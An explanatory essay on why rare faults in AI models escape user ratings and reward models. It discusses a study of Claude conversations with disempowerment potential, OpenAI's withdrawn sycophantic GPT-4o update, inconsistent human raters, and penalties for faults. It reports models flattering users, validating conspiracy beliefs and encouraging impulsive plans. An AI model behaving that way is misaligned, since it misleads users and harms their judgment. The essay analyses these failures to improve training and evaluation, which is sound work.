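*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to check 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for "disempowerment potential". A conversation had this potential if it could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments, or lead the user to act against their values. In one severe pattern, the model confirmed users' beliefs that government agencies or relatives were conspiring against them.

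Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, with distorted beliefs the most common at 0.076%. If the classifier had wrongly rated 0.04% of other conversations as severe, more than half of that 0.076% would be false alarms. The researchers checked the classifier against human labels, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's on a four-level scale. An error of one level could still confuse moderate and severe cases, and the researchers caution against treating the rates as precise.

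Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than average.

This does not show that users liked the distortion itself. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. The result also combines moderate and severe cases, so it may not hold for severe cases alone.

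The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Approval was well below average when users seemed to regret sending a message or making a decision that the model had shaped, but above average when users had apparently come to believe something false. People who adopt a false belief don't know that anything went wrong, so they can enjoy the model's agreement without noticing the error.

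A reward model's scores need not match users' approval. Sharma and colleagues tested an Anthropic reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. They used 360 invented prompts chosen because they tended to draw out disempowering replies. Selecting the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses did not much change the share of disempowering replies. On average, this result is closer to the missed fault in the table than to the liked one. The prompts were not representative of ordinary use, and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent.

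### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model too sycophantic. The updated model praised users too readily and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained and tested the update.

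The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, whose ratings and usage suggested that they liked the model. But some expert testers who had talked to the model said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the aggregate figures, and it released the model.

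A larger user trial would probably not have changed the decision. If users liked the sycophantic replies, adding more users would have made the favorable result look more certain. The testers were more useful because they judged whether the model behaved as it should, as well as whether they enjoyed using it. But they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

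One case can't show that testers' impressions are generally better than user data. OpenAI investigated this release because it went wrong, and did not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. The case does show how approval can hide a fault, but OpenAI gave no rate for the sycophantic replies, so it's unclear how rare a fault has to be before testers miss it.

OpenAI said that in future it would block a release over behavior problems even if user trials looked good, and that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

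### Choices made up on the spot

The calculations so far assume that raters who notice a fault have a settled opinion of it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many raters don't. Psychologists have long found that people answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, or form one from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues think this is especially likely when raters judge unfamiliar or value-laden matters, such as how harmful a request is.

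In one existing dataset of human ratings, a rater scored the same exchange as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In that exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and the model offered help. In another existing dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring its alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to increase a reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown.

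The researchers found three pairs of requests that they considered to differ only in wording. In 16.7% of 281 cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. Three pairs are a small sample, and a rater could see some difference between the reactor requests, but a gap of 100 points is hard to justify.

Random errors would partly cancel out in a large dataset, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that these errors may not be random. Raters who were less consistent than the median gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Excluding them raised the average rating and changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

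Part of that link may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Carelessness is another possible explanation, although the researchers report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. They have not shown that removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

Unstable opinions make rare faults even harder to detect from raters' choices. Suppose raters who notice a fault reject the response only 80% of the time, because the fault's wording or the quality of the rest of the response sometimes sways them. The better model's advantage then falls from 0.025 to 0.015 percentage points, and detecting it takes 87 million comparisons instead of 31 million.

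### Collecting rare cases on purpose

Developers can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed by choosing prompts that provoke the fault. If it appears in 20% of responses to these prompts, and raters still notice half of the cases, about 780 comparisons are enough. Ordinary prompts would require 40,000 times as many. Raters may also notice a larger share of cases when the fault appears regularly.

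Like red-team prompts, prompts chosen to elicit a fault cannot show how common it is in ordinary use. If invented sources normally occur in 0.1% of responses and wrong dates in 1%, a team might choose prompts that raise both to 20% of its collected responses. The data would then not show that wrong dates are normally ten times as common. Giving the two faults equal weight in training may be sensible if invented sources do more damage, but the team has to make that decision itself, and it needs a separate random sample of ordinary use to know the normal rates.

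In October 2025, OpenAI reported that targeted work with more than 170 mental-health experts had cut the share of unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. A percentage reduction alone does not show how common a fault is, because a fall from 10% to 3% and a fall from 0.1% to 0.03% are both reductions of 70%.

Even with suitable prompts, a reward model learns about a fault from a comparison only if exactly one response has it. If both responses are sycophantic, the model learns nothing about sycophancy when a rater chooses the better-written one. Pairs with only one faulty response can be scarce even in data collected for safety training. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares a safety dataset of 63,094 pairs with a filtered version of 5,406 pairs (8.6% as many), in which every prompt has one safe and one unsafe response. Other filtering may account for some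 of the reduction.

Developers can also build mixed pairs from responses that people have already labeled individually. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) did this with BeaverTails, a dataset with several safe and unsafe responses to each of about 16,000 prompts. It paired every safe response with every unsafe one, up to 50 pairs per prompt. Five safe responses and ten unsafe ones make 50 pairs, so there are far more pairs than human judgments behind them.

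A model may not learn from mixed pairs even when there are many of them. After standard training on the BeaverTails pairs, one model still gave harmful responses to 58.5% of prompts in tests unlike its training data. Introducing the pairs in stages reduced this to 23.2%.

### Rules and penalties

Raters could also check each response against a list of rules, such as not citing nonexistent sources and not threatening the user, instead of giving only an overall preference. A rater who prefers the more charming of two responses can then still record that it contains a false statement. If the responses come from a random sample, these labels also let researchers calculate a violation rate, which they can't do from preferences alone. But raters can miss rare violations just as they miss rare faults in a comparison.

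Labels can also record how serious a violation is, unlike a choice between two responses. If raters always reject both threats and clumsy sentences, their choices do not show that threats should score lower. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trained a reward model on written guidelines and degrees of severity. The model identified the less serious of two violations more accurately than the alternatives did, mostly because of the training examples of differing severity. However, much of the test used pairs built the same way as the training data, so it does not show that the model would rank unfamiliar violations correctly.

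Written principles can cover behavior that no rater has seen. A rule against threatening users applies whether threats occur once in a thousand responses or once in a billion. A person or another model still has to check whether responses follow the rule. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its published principles already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. It concluded that stating its goals was not enough without strong tests.

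Developers can also subtract a penalty from the score of any response that shows a particular fault. In the earlier table, raters chose the liked fault 60% of the time, so it scores about 0.4 points higher. A penalty of 0.4 would keep the fault at 0.1% during training, and a penalty of 5 would reduce it to about 0.001% even with weak training. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but did not test it in practice. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal, according to a system card passage quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*.

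Penalizing a rare fault requires an accurate detector, because even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most of the penalized responses are good ones. A model trained against an inaccurate detector for threats might learn not to threaten users, but also not to write villains' dialogue in stories. A heavier penalty would increase both effects.

The penalty also has no direct effect unless the fault appears during training, and a one-in-a-million fault probably won't. To penalize a very rare fault, developers therefore still need prompts that provoke it. They also need a random sample of ordinary use to check whether the fault has become rarer there.
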